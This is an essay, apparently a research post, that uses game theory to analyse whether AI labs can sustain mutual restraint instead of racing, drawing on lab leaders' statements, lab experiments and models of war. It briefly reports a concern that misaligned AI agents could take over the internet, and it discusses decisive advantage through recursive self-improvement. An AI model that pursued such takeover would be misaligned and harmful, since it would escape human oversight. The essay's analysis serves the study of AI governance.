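Deadlock requires a benefit from racing that remains when every lab races, and revenue could be one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that more capable models bring in much more money, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. If better models enlarge the whole market, labs may earn more when they all race than when they all hold back.

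In a version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries earn returns while they wait for AGI. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the countries collect those returns for nine rounds on average. Both then prefer the mutual race if it gives each of them more than c/9 extra per round.

A pause might also fail to reduce the risk. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, declined to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He objected that only the signatories would have stopped. He also argued that a ten-year moratorium could make matters worse because chips would keep improving, and by the time it ended a lone programmer might have the computing power of a data center. Some leaders may also expect AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, which gives them a personal reason to avoid any delay.

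These arguments are most convincing while the risk is modest. They also conflict with what some of the leaders now say they want.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other large AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so." He added that it would need international collaboration, because a pause by one company, or even the whole West, would be no use without agreement on at least minimum standards.

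In a joint session with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei expected AGI sooner but said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline. He said he could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down" was very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work that out.

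When the moderator suggested that everyone should hope for slower progress, either Amodei or Hassabis replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* and Fudenberg and Koh attribute the reply to Amodei, but the World Economic Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis.

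Taken at face value, these statements are evidence against deadlock, since both men prefer a general slowdown to a general race. They are weaker evidence on whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma because each would like to slow down but none will do so alone. This is true of both games. Hassabis's answer to Chang comes closest to settling the matter, but she asked whether he would advocate a pause by everyone, not whether he would keep to it if he could overtake his rivals by breaking it.

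There are also reasons to discount the statements. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, noted that Hassabis's answer was easy to give, since nobody expects all the competitors to agree to a pause soon. A lab that intended to race would also have reason to promise to reciprocate, because in both games it gains if its rival believes the promise and holds back. Amodei's argument supported export controls that would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Both men have since taken further steps, though neither step commits a lab to restraint. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports Hassabis's proposal for labs to coordinate a slowdown if testing finds major risks, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories of a statement on pacing AI development.

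Both companies have kept racing, but this does not prove the statements insincere, because racing is also the best response to a racing rival in a stag hunt. It would be better evidence if a lab passed up a clear chance to get ahead while its rivals were visibly holding back.

Two leaders may fail to sustain restraint even if both are completely sincere. If one lab has stag hunt preferences and its rival has prisoner's dilemma preferences, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to race. Sustained restraint then requires a threat of retaliation against the rival, along with all the conditions that make such a threat effective.

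### Caring about being ahead

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often refuse deals that would benefit them because the other side would benefit more. He modeled a state's utility as its own payoff minus k times the gap between the other side's payoff and its own, where k measures how much the state cares about the gap. The same argument applies to companies that want to lead.

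With the standard payoffs, mutual restraint is still worth 3 and a mutual race 1, because neither creates a gap between the labs. Racing alone is now worth 5 + 5k, which raises the minimum δ for grim trigger from 1/2 to (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k), or 0.78 when k = 1. The stag hunt above becomes a prisoner's dilemma once k exceeds 2/3, because racing alone, at 3 + 3k, is then worth more than mutual restraint, at 5.

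Deadlock requires the labs' payoffs to be unequal in one of the mutual outcomes. Suppose that a mutual race would give the stronger lab 2 points and the weaker lab 1. The stronger lab values the race at 2 + k, so it prefers racing to mutual restraint when k is above 1. A trailing lab can also prefer racing if a slowdown would preserve its rival's lead. If mutual restraint gives the leader 4 points and the trailing lab 2, while a race gives each of them 1, the trailing lab prefers to race when k is above 1/2.

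Two replies published in 1991 narrow Grieco's objection. Duncan Snidal showed that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two players. With more players, two that cooperate can both gain on the rest. This is less reassuring for a slowdown, since two labs that slow down together both fall behind the others. Robert Powell argued that states care about relative gains because of what a stronger state can do with its advantage, especially through war. He added that the problem largely disappears where using force would hurt the attacker too much to be worthwhile.

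By Powell's reasoning, a lab should care about a rival's lead only to the extent that the rival can use it to do lasting harm. Being ahead also brings in customers, but the ordinary payoffs already include that revenue, so the remarks at Davos by Hassabis about returning to the top of the leaderboards and by Amodei about producing the best models need not show a separate concern with rank. Such a concern seems more plausible between countries. Amodei was confident that he could settle matters with Hassabis but not with geopolitical adversaries, which suggests that k is small toward Google DeepMind and large toward Chinese labs. He would need to be satisfied about both to accept a general slowdown.

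## How long the game is expected to last

The threat of retaliation can restrain a lab only if the lab expects a later round in which a rival can retaliate and cares enough about that round. Cooperation therefore depends on how long the players expect the game to last, how quickly they can respond to each other, and whether they can foresee when it will end.

### When the players can see the end

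Backward induction is the argument that a known last round rules out cooperation in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. It applies equally to 200 rounds and 200,000. But it requires common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each player knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit. The reasoning is also hard for real people to carry out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report on the hundred-round experiment, doubted that anyone could reason backward through that many moves.

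Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt can restore cooperation even among perfect reasoners. Suppose one player thinks there is a small chance, q, that the other is capable only of tit for tat. The other player is in fact free to choose, and reasons as follows:

1. If I ever depart from tit for tat, I reveal that I am an ordinary self-interested player. Backward induction then applies, and we both defect in every remaining round.
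2. Departing therefore earns me one temptation payoff at most.
3. Imitating tit for tat earns me more the longer the game has left to run. My opponent can secure an amount that grows with the number of remaining rounds by cooperating until I defect, and an imitator of tit for tat never ends up far behind its opponent.
4. If enough rounds remain, I should imitate.

With the standard payoffs, the formula guarantees imitation while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. That threshold is 62 rounds if q is 10 percent and 602 if q is 1 percent. The upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects does not depend on the length of the game, so cooperation fills nearly all of a long enough game. This limit is loose, and cooperation may last much closer to the end.

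The result is weaker when the doubt is about payoffs. If each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as in a stag hunt, cooperation until the last few rounds is one equilibrium among several. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, and the other is known to have ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the only equilibrium is constant defection. A lab leader who persuades rivals that he might prefer restraint therefore achieves little in a game with a known end, unless he thinks they might prefer it too.

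Doubt about when the game will end can make cooperation possible, just as doubt about the rival can. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

People in experiments with a known last round cooperate for a while. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behavior well. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. Players gradually learned to cooperate up to some chosen round and defect from then on. With experience, they began defecting earlier, as backward induction predicts, but this shift could be very slow. It may also stop before cooperation disappears. In *Resilient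 cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection moved earlier for about a week and then settled, with roughly 40 percent of the players acting as resilient cooperators. A known end therefore reduces cooperation less than backward induction predicts, at least among people playing for small stakes.

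### Cooperation when the end is random

Experimenters control δ by giving the game a known probability of ending after each round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects. The subjects played many games in a row, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the estimated percentage of subjects who cooperate in the first round, for payoffs equivalent to the standard ones with the temptation payoff lowered from 5 to 4.

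| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, while experienced players respond strongly. This matters for labs, which are playing a single game with no practice rounds.

Players often fail to cooperate even where theory allows it. By the fifteenth game, 53 percent of players opened with cooperation in treatments where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17 percent where it could not. A high δ does not guarantee cooperation either. In the seventh game, the cooperation rate was 86 percent in one treatment and about a third in another, although δ was 0.875 in both. The main difference was the loss from cooperating with a defector, which was about ten times as large in the second treatment.

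The formula for grim trigger leaves that loss out, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate never expects to suffer it. A player who is unsure has to consider it. Suppose the rival plays either grim trigger or constant defection. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger is the better choice only if the rival is at least this likely to be playing it too:

| δ | Required chance that the rival plays grim trigger |
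|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At the theoretical minimum δ of 0.5, cooperation requires complete trust. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when a 50 percent chance that the other player will cooperate is enough to justify it, which here means a δ of at least 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that 63 percent of experienced players cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 20 percent where it was not. Cooperation rates were high only when δ was well above the risk-dominance threshold. For labs, the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 are therefore minimums for cooperation, and a δ just above them is little reason to expect it.

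### What δ is made of

Outside the laboratory nobody announces δ, but we can build it from three quantities:

- r, the interest rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a year later;
- h, the hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that the game ends, given that it has not ended yet;
- Δ, the time between a move and the other player's reply.

With a constant hazard, the game survives for a time Δ with probability exp(−hΔ). A payoff that arrives after that time is worth exp(−rΔ) of its value today. Multiplying the two gives

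δ = exp(−(r + h)Δ).

Cooperation needs δ to be at least some threshold δ*. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on how slow the reply can be:

Δ ≤ ln(1/δ*)/(r + h).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that r is 0.1 and the hazard h is 0.5 a year. The game then has a 39 percent chance of ending within a year and lasts two more years on average. For tit for tat, which has a threshold of 2/3, the limit on reply time is ln(1.5)/0.6 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. If replies take longer than that, a player does better by defecting. The next table keeps r at 0.1 and varies h.

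| h per year | Chance of ending within a year | Slowest reply for tit for tat | Slowest reply for grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 24 months | 42 months |
| 0.5 | 39% | 8 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 63% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 86% | 2 months | 4 months |

The formula treats impatience and the risk of an ending as interchangeable, but people respond to them somewhat differently. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that, at the same overall discount rate, subjects defected more when they expected the interaction to last longer. The formula also assumes that the players' moves do not affect what they receive after the game ends. That assumption fails if one player ends the game by winning it, or if a disaster ends it for everyone.

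### The trench truces

Axelrod's account of the First World War truces known as "live and let live", in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, relies on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries and letters. The players were battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards. Axelrod argued that they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because killing enemy soldiers would help a battalion survive if a major battle came, whatever the other side did, but both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing.

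Some truces began when both sides stopped firing at mealtimes or in bad weather. The soldiers backed them with threats. German snipers showed their skill by firing at a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and some units answered each breach of a truce with two or three of their own. In the formula, Δ was very short, and h was low because the front hardly moved.

Battalions rotated out of the line about every eight days, which might have given each truce a known last day and caused it to unravel. According to Axelrod, the truces survived because outgoing soldiers told their replacements about the local understandings, which turned a series of short games into one long one.

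The generals wanted the truces to stop but could not easily tell who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled. Then the commanders began ordering raids on enemy trenches by groups of ten to two hundred men. Nobody could fake a raid, because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. According to Axelrod, the raids destroyed the truces, although the British command had ordered them for other reasons. The opposing battalions still faced each other for just as long, but they were no longer free to choose restraint.

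Several scholars reject Axelrod's reading. In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2008) argued that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire made them safer right away, and commanders had to manipulate the situation to get them to shoot. In a post for Good Authority, he noted that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in 1986. If they are right, the soldiers did not need the threat of retaliation to keep them from shooting, and the truces are weak evidence about δ.

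The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a round. When the enemy returns fire within minutes, one observer can call it a future punishment and another an immediate risk. The artillery provides some evidence for Axelrod's view. Gunners were less exposed to retaliation, and by his account they had less interest in the truces, so the infantry gave them food and asked them not to start trouble. This suggests that exposure to retaliation mattered, but not that soldiers would have gained by shooting if the enemy hadn't retaliated.

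The sociologist Kazuo Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, also objected that occasional attacks and reprisals did not escalate, whereas two players using strict tit for tat would have kept retaliating. Axelrod himself suggested that some process damped the retaliation. The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, called the truces arguably the best detailed application of the prisoner's dilemma to a real case, but still judged its success greatly overstated. The truces are therefore weak evidence that a long future sustains restraint.

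### Rounds and endings for AI labs

Labs do not take turns on a schedule, so a round here means the time from one lab's breach until its rival's response begins to hurt it. That time depends on the kind of restraint. The delays below are assumptions, with r = 0.1 and h = 0.5 as before.

| Breach | Assumed reply | Delay | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a thinner safety report than promised | The rival thins its own next report | 3 months | 0.86 |
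| Releasing a model before testing is complete | The rival brings forward its own release | 6 months | 0.74 |
| Starting a larger training run than agreed | The rival notices, then trains a model of its own | 18 months | 0.41 |

On these assumptions, tit for tat could sustain restraint over safety reports and releases, but even grim trigger could not sustain it over training runs, where δ falls below 1/2. Part of the delay in responding to a breach over training runs is due to secrecy. The rest is the time it takes to train a model, which would remain even if the rival noticed the breach at once.

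The value of h is the sum of the contributions from each separate cause that could end the game. For example, an h of 0.5 could consist of 0.3 for automated AI research, 0.1 for nationalization and 0.1 for bankruptcy. These causes would affect the game in different ways.

Automated research could end the game by letting one lab improve its models faster than any rival could respond. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. He did not forecast when competition between labs would end. But if the labs expected the game to last another nine months on average, h would be 1.33, and labs playing tit for tat would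 need to reply within about three and a half months.

Faster research lowers δ only if it shortens the time left by a larger proportion than the time needed to reply. If it halved both, hΔ would stay the same. But a reply also requires people to notice a breach, agree on what it means and change their plans, and automating research may not speed up those steps much.

Nationalization would resemble the trench raids, because a government that took control of the labs could order them to race even if their leaders preferred restraint. It could also order them to slow down. Bankruptcy would remove one lab and leave the others playing. Its main effect might come earlier, because a lab that expects to run out of money has a high h of its own, and rivals that know this have less reason to trust it.

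A constant hazard also makes every round alike, which may make cooperation look easier to sustain than it is. Suppose the labs all know that by a certain date the hazard will be too high for any cooperation. They will defect from that date on, so the round before it is effectively the last, and backward induction starts there. Uncertainty about the date helps sustain cooperation, as does the kind of doubt that Kreps and colleagues described. But their guarantee requires many rounds, and two years of play with a reply every three months gives only eight, too few for it to apply at any value of q.

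### A race with a finish line

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the expected length of the race in its model of AI development. Two developers compete to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, which takes W rounds of safe work. They share a market benefit b each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize B. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones avoid the cost and move at a higher speed s, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Others may also discover unsafe work in any round, and its developer then earns nothing for that round.

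In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers can each expect half of B, and they take W rounds to get it. Two unsafe developers get there s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off safe when s(1 − p) < 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, however, so safe strategies spread through the population only when the risk is higher still:

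p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these values, developers would do better if they all worked safely, but competition pushes them all to work unsafely.

The model also includes a conditional strategy, tit for tat, with safe work as cooperation. In a short race this strategy has the same 78 percent threshold as unconditional safety, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and copying it afterward never closes the gap. In a long race the benefits from each round matter more than the prize, and safe strategies can win at lower levels of risk.

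The paper's formulas give the number of rounds a race must last before safety gains the advantage over unsafe development. With p = 60 percent, a 10 percent chance of discovery per round and a prize 2,500 times the per-round benefit, that number is about 22,000 for unconditional safety and about 2,900 for the conditional strategy. Much of the difference comes from the formulas' questionable assumption that a conditional player that switches to unsafe work bears no risk of a setback. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the conditional strategy would need about 19,000 rounds.

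Han and colleagues also conclude that society should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they measure social welfare by the developers' own average payoffs, so this conclusion does not apply to risks that fall on everyone else. They also acknowledge that W is fixed in the model, although the discovery of unsafe work might delay the finish.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar game on 338 people. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. In exploratory analysis, people chose it more often after their rival had done so, and falling behind encouraged it. The experiment did not vary the expected length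 of the race, so the model's main prediction remains untested.

Labs have reasons to see their race as either long or short. Their large and growing revenues resemble the per-round benefits of a long race, in which a lab that does unsafe work still loses something when its rivals respond. A lab that expects automated research to produce a lasting winner soon is in a short race, and it has reason to cut corners even if its rivals promise to copy whatever it does.

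## A winner who ends the game

A lab that expects competition to end soon has less to fear from retaliation. In the formula for δ, competition ends at the same rate whether the lab has cooperated or defected. But defecting may itself end the game in the defector's favor by giving it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate.

### The chance of winning outright

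Suppose two labs are both holding back under the threat of grim trigger, and one of them considers breaking the arrangement. The breach earns it T in the current round. With probability q, it also brings a permanent win worth w in every later round. Otherwise the attempt fails, the rival retaliates, and both defect from then on for P a round. The breach is therefore worth

T + δ[qw + (1 − q)P]/(1 − δ),

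while continued restraint is worth R/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint can last only if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qw + (1 − q)P].

When q is zero, this is the earlier condition for grim trigger. Solving for q gives the highest chance of a permanent win that restraint can withstand:

q ≤ [(T − P) − (T − R)/δ]/(w − P).

With the standard payoffs and a win worth 10 points a round, the right-hand side is (4 − 2/δ)/9. At δ = 0.9, q must stay below about 0.20. As δ approaches 1, this bound rises toward (R − P)/(w − P), which is 2/9 here, and greater patience cannot raise it above that. The table gives the highest tolerable q for other values of w.

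| Value of winning per round (w) | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 | δ approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 10 | 7% | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 4% | 9% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Greater patience doesn't sustain cooperation here, because a more patient lab gives more weight to both the permanent prize and the permanent punishment. It only reduces the relative weight of the one-round gain, T − R, and that weight is already small at δ = 0.9. Faster replies also raise δ, but they help only if the rival can respond in time to stop the attempt from succeeding, which lowers q.

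The condition also assumes that each lab is certain the other is holding back. A lab with doubts has to consider that its rival might win. As before, the rival plays either grim trigger or constant defection, and δ = 0.9. This example also assumes that a lab can win outright only while its rival is holding back, and that from then on the winner gets 10 points a round and the loser gets nothing. Without any chance of a permanent win, restraint is the better choice if the rival is at least 6 percent likely to be playing grim trigger. That threshold rises to 19 percent when q is 10 percent, and to 82 percent when q is 19 percent. If the loser gets −10 points a round instead of nothing, the threshold is 58 percent when q is 10 percent. Cooperation therefore becomes fragile well before q reaches its limit.

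The race that follows a failed attempt may also eventually produce a permanent winner. For two evenly matched and very patient labs, such a race is worth the average of winning and losing. If winning is worth 10 points a round and losing 0, that average is 5, which is more than the 3 points from mutual restraint. Both labs would rather race, and the game becomes a deadlock. The threat of a race deters them only if losing is worth less than −4 points a round, which depends on how badly they expect the winner to treat the loser.

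### What the folk theorems for changing games require

The ordinary folk theorem assumes that the players face the same game in every round. In a stochastic game, the situation, called the state, can change between rounds, depending on chance and the players' actions. An absorbing state is one that the game never leaves once it has entered, such as a permanent win.

*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to games of this kind. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) then extended it to players who see the state but get only imperfect public signals of each other's actions. Both results require conditions that limit how much the starting state matters in the long run. Dutta requires that the long-run payoffs the players can reach, and the payoff each can be held down to, be the same from every starting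 state. Hörner and colleagues assume that the equilibrium payoffs of very patient players do not depend on where the game starts.

One way to guarantee this is for the game to be irreducible. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) uses a version in which no single player can stop the others from moving the game to any state, so the present state has little effect on the distant future. A permanent win is the opposite case, because it lets one player determine the distant future for everyone.

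*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2014) points out that all these assumptions exclude games with several absorbing states that have different equilibrium payoffs. A race that either of two labs could win permanently has at least two such states.

This means that the theorems no longer guarantee cooperation in such a race, though it may still be possible, and that greater patience may not make it any easier. Renault and Ziliotto give an example in which the first player can end the game at once, taking half a point a round forever and leaving the second player nothing. The players could instead share 1 point a round, but only if the first takes all of it for some number of rounds and an irreversible move then gives all of it to the second. The split is exactly equal only when some whole-number power of the discount factor δ equals 1/2, such as at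 δ = 0.5, 0.707 and 0.794. Sharing is an equilibrium at those values, but at every other value, however close to 1, the first player ends the game at once.

### Promises about a future lead

A lab that expects to get ahead could promise not to exploit its lead. Political scientists have studied why rivals may not believe such promises, mostly to explain why wars break out when both sides would be better off with a deal.

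James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Fearon argues that repetition cannot make them cooperate, however much they care about the future, because a player who wrongly trusts the other may be killed before he can retaliate. Under the condition on q, patience can still sustain peace if a shot in the back is unlikely enough to succeed and the prize is small enough. Fearon's claim holds only when q is above the limit.

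The second problem arises when one side is growing stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models two states dividing a flow of benefits worth 1 a round. Suppose a war destroys 20 percent of the flow and gives the rest to the winner. The states are equally strong now, but from the next round on, one will have an 80 percent chance of winning a war.

1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a round.
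2. If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a round from a war, and will accept no less as the price of peace.
3. That leaves the declining state with 0.36, so if it is patient enough it fights now.

An even split would give each state 0.50, more than either can expect from fighting now. The rising state would promise to keep to that split, but would have no reason to do so after growing stronger. In general, a patient declining state fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

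*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds the same mechanism behind coups, civil wars and political parties that lock in their policies before losing office. Bargaining must break down when the amount one side can secure for itself is expected to shift by more than the two sides together would gain by avoiding a fight. No such shift occurs in an ordinary repeated game, because the players' positions are the same in every round.

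For a lab, the equivalent of attacking early is abandoning restraint while it still has a chance of winning. This problem can arise even when both sides act in good faith and understand each other. In Fearon's model, each side knows exactly what the other wants, and the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. So even a lab leader who sincerely wants to share power today would have to convince rivals that the company will act the same way once those rivals can no longer do anything about it.

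Sudden shifts in power are more likely to lead to conflict than gradual ones. Powell (2006) discusses another of Fearon's models, in which states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength. As long as each concession changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight, because they can adjust the terms step by step. They can end up fighting if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would change the balance sharply. By analogy, labs could more easily keep renegotiating an agreement if capabilities grew smoothly than if one lab might suddenly acquire a capability that settled the contest.

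Historical evidence gives these models only limited support. Powell suggests that differences in economic growth have shifted military power too slowly to cause wars in this way. Fearon notes that German leaders ran serious risks in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. But he also notes that nobody in that crisis seems to have reasoned that the advantage of striking first made war unavoidable. The mechanism would matter more if AI shifted power much faster than economic growth has. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this competition creates a significant risk of preemptive war before any one state develops superintelligence.

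### Sharing or capping the prize

The players could agree to make the prize smaller if its size is the problem. With δ = 0.9 and an even chance of winning outright, restraint lasts as long as a win is worth no more than about 4.6 points a round. A lab that would win 10 points a round would have to give up at least 54 percent of them. If an attempt to win were certain to succeed, the limit would be about 2.8 points, slightly less than the lab earns each round from mutual restraint.

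In the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce the rivals' incentive to attack. A rising state may even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In Roussel and colleagues' model, benefits that spill over to the loser reduce the winner's advantage and so make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

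A promise to share after winning has the same commitment problem, since by then nobody can punish the winner for keeping everything. The arrangement has to be binding before either lab wins. For example, two labs could each hold a large stake in the other's profits, or a government could tax the winner's gains.

This is easier for companies than for states. The gunslingers' problem exists only because there is no sheriff, whereas two American labs are subject to the same government and courts. No authority could enforce such a contract between an American lab and a Chinese one. Even within one country, enforcement works only while the state remains stronger than the winner. Capping the prize could therefore work for a commercial victory, but it could not restrain a company whose AI let it ignore the courts.

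### The case for a decisive advantage in AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a technological and general superiority sufficient to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The condition on q requires much less. A lab could escape retaliation by taking so much of the market that its rivals ran out of money, even if it could not dominate anyone else. So evidence that no lab could take over the world does not show that no lab could win the competition.

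The main argument that someone could win rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. This process can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If two labs follow the same path three months apart, the leader is 19 percent more capable when capabilities double every year, and eight times as capable when they double every month.

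Whether an eightfold lead is decisive depends on what it takes to win. If winning requires AI above some absolute level, the leader has three months to make its win permanent before the rival reaches that level too. If the leader instead has to be several times more capable than the rival, the opportunity lasts as long as the rapid growth does.

### The case against it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to gain power over everyone with less advanced AI. That may require a very large lead, such as having reached level 30 when competitors are at level 15, whereas proponents of racing seem to imagine that at some level of capability, being one level ahead is enough. Military strength may also depend on how many drones and other weapons a country can manufacture, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

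They give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open. If adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. Followers can also train on the outputs of the leader's models. Labs' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five can keep out the most capable state-backed thieves. A country that feared imminent defeat could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centers.

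Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the argument from an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement becomes very fast. A lab or country gains an advantage only if it keeps control of its AI, and such rapid development makes losing control more likely. A winner is therefore less likely, but only because of the greater risk that everyone loses.

These arguments lead them to reduce the payoff from racing alone in their version of the prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint. This removes the temptation to race, so grim trigger could in principle sustain restraint at any δ. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but that order is in dispute. A lower chance of winning does not remove the temptation if the prize is large enough. If a win is worth 100 points a round, even the most patient labs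 cannot sustain restraint when the chance of winning is just over 2 percent.

Some of the barriers also protect countries better than companies. OpenAI cannot bomb Anthropic's data centers, and a foreign government that stole Anthropic's model would have no reason to give it to OpenAI. Diminishing returns and the relative ease of catching up are the barriers that apply most directly between American labs.

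*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition without a permanent win. It uses the same kind of profits as *Racing to Ruin*. A follower's profits never fall to zero, however far behind it is, and it can keep developing. In the equilibrium with pacing, the leader at some point pauses while the follower races to catch up. The leader would not pause if the follower might then overtake it and shut it out permanently, or if one more push would let the leader permanently shut out the follower.

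### What the evidence showed in late 2026

The leading labs' released models have been close, and the lead has changed hands quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June, according to ProPakistani (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which gave Anthropic the lead for the first time in more than a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 169. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gives a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. Just over a week later, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

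A separate index gives a similar picture. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

If being ahead already made a lab improve faster than its rivals, the leader in June should have begun to pull away, but it didn't. Before this year's releases, the best score on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so even the five-point gap between the scores of 169 and 174 represented only about four months of progress. This is good evidence that no lab has had a self-sustaining lead in released models. It is weaker evidence about the labs' overall positions, because they also have stronger unreleased models. It is also little help in predicting what will happen if AI does much more of the research. The record rose 13 points between June and November, about twice the earlier rate.

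The labs have given different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

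This differed from Amodei's account a month earlier of a drastic acceleration driven by AI. By the end of November, Google DeepMind's position had moved closer to his. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

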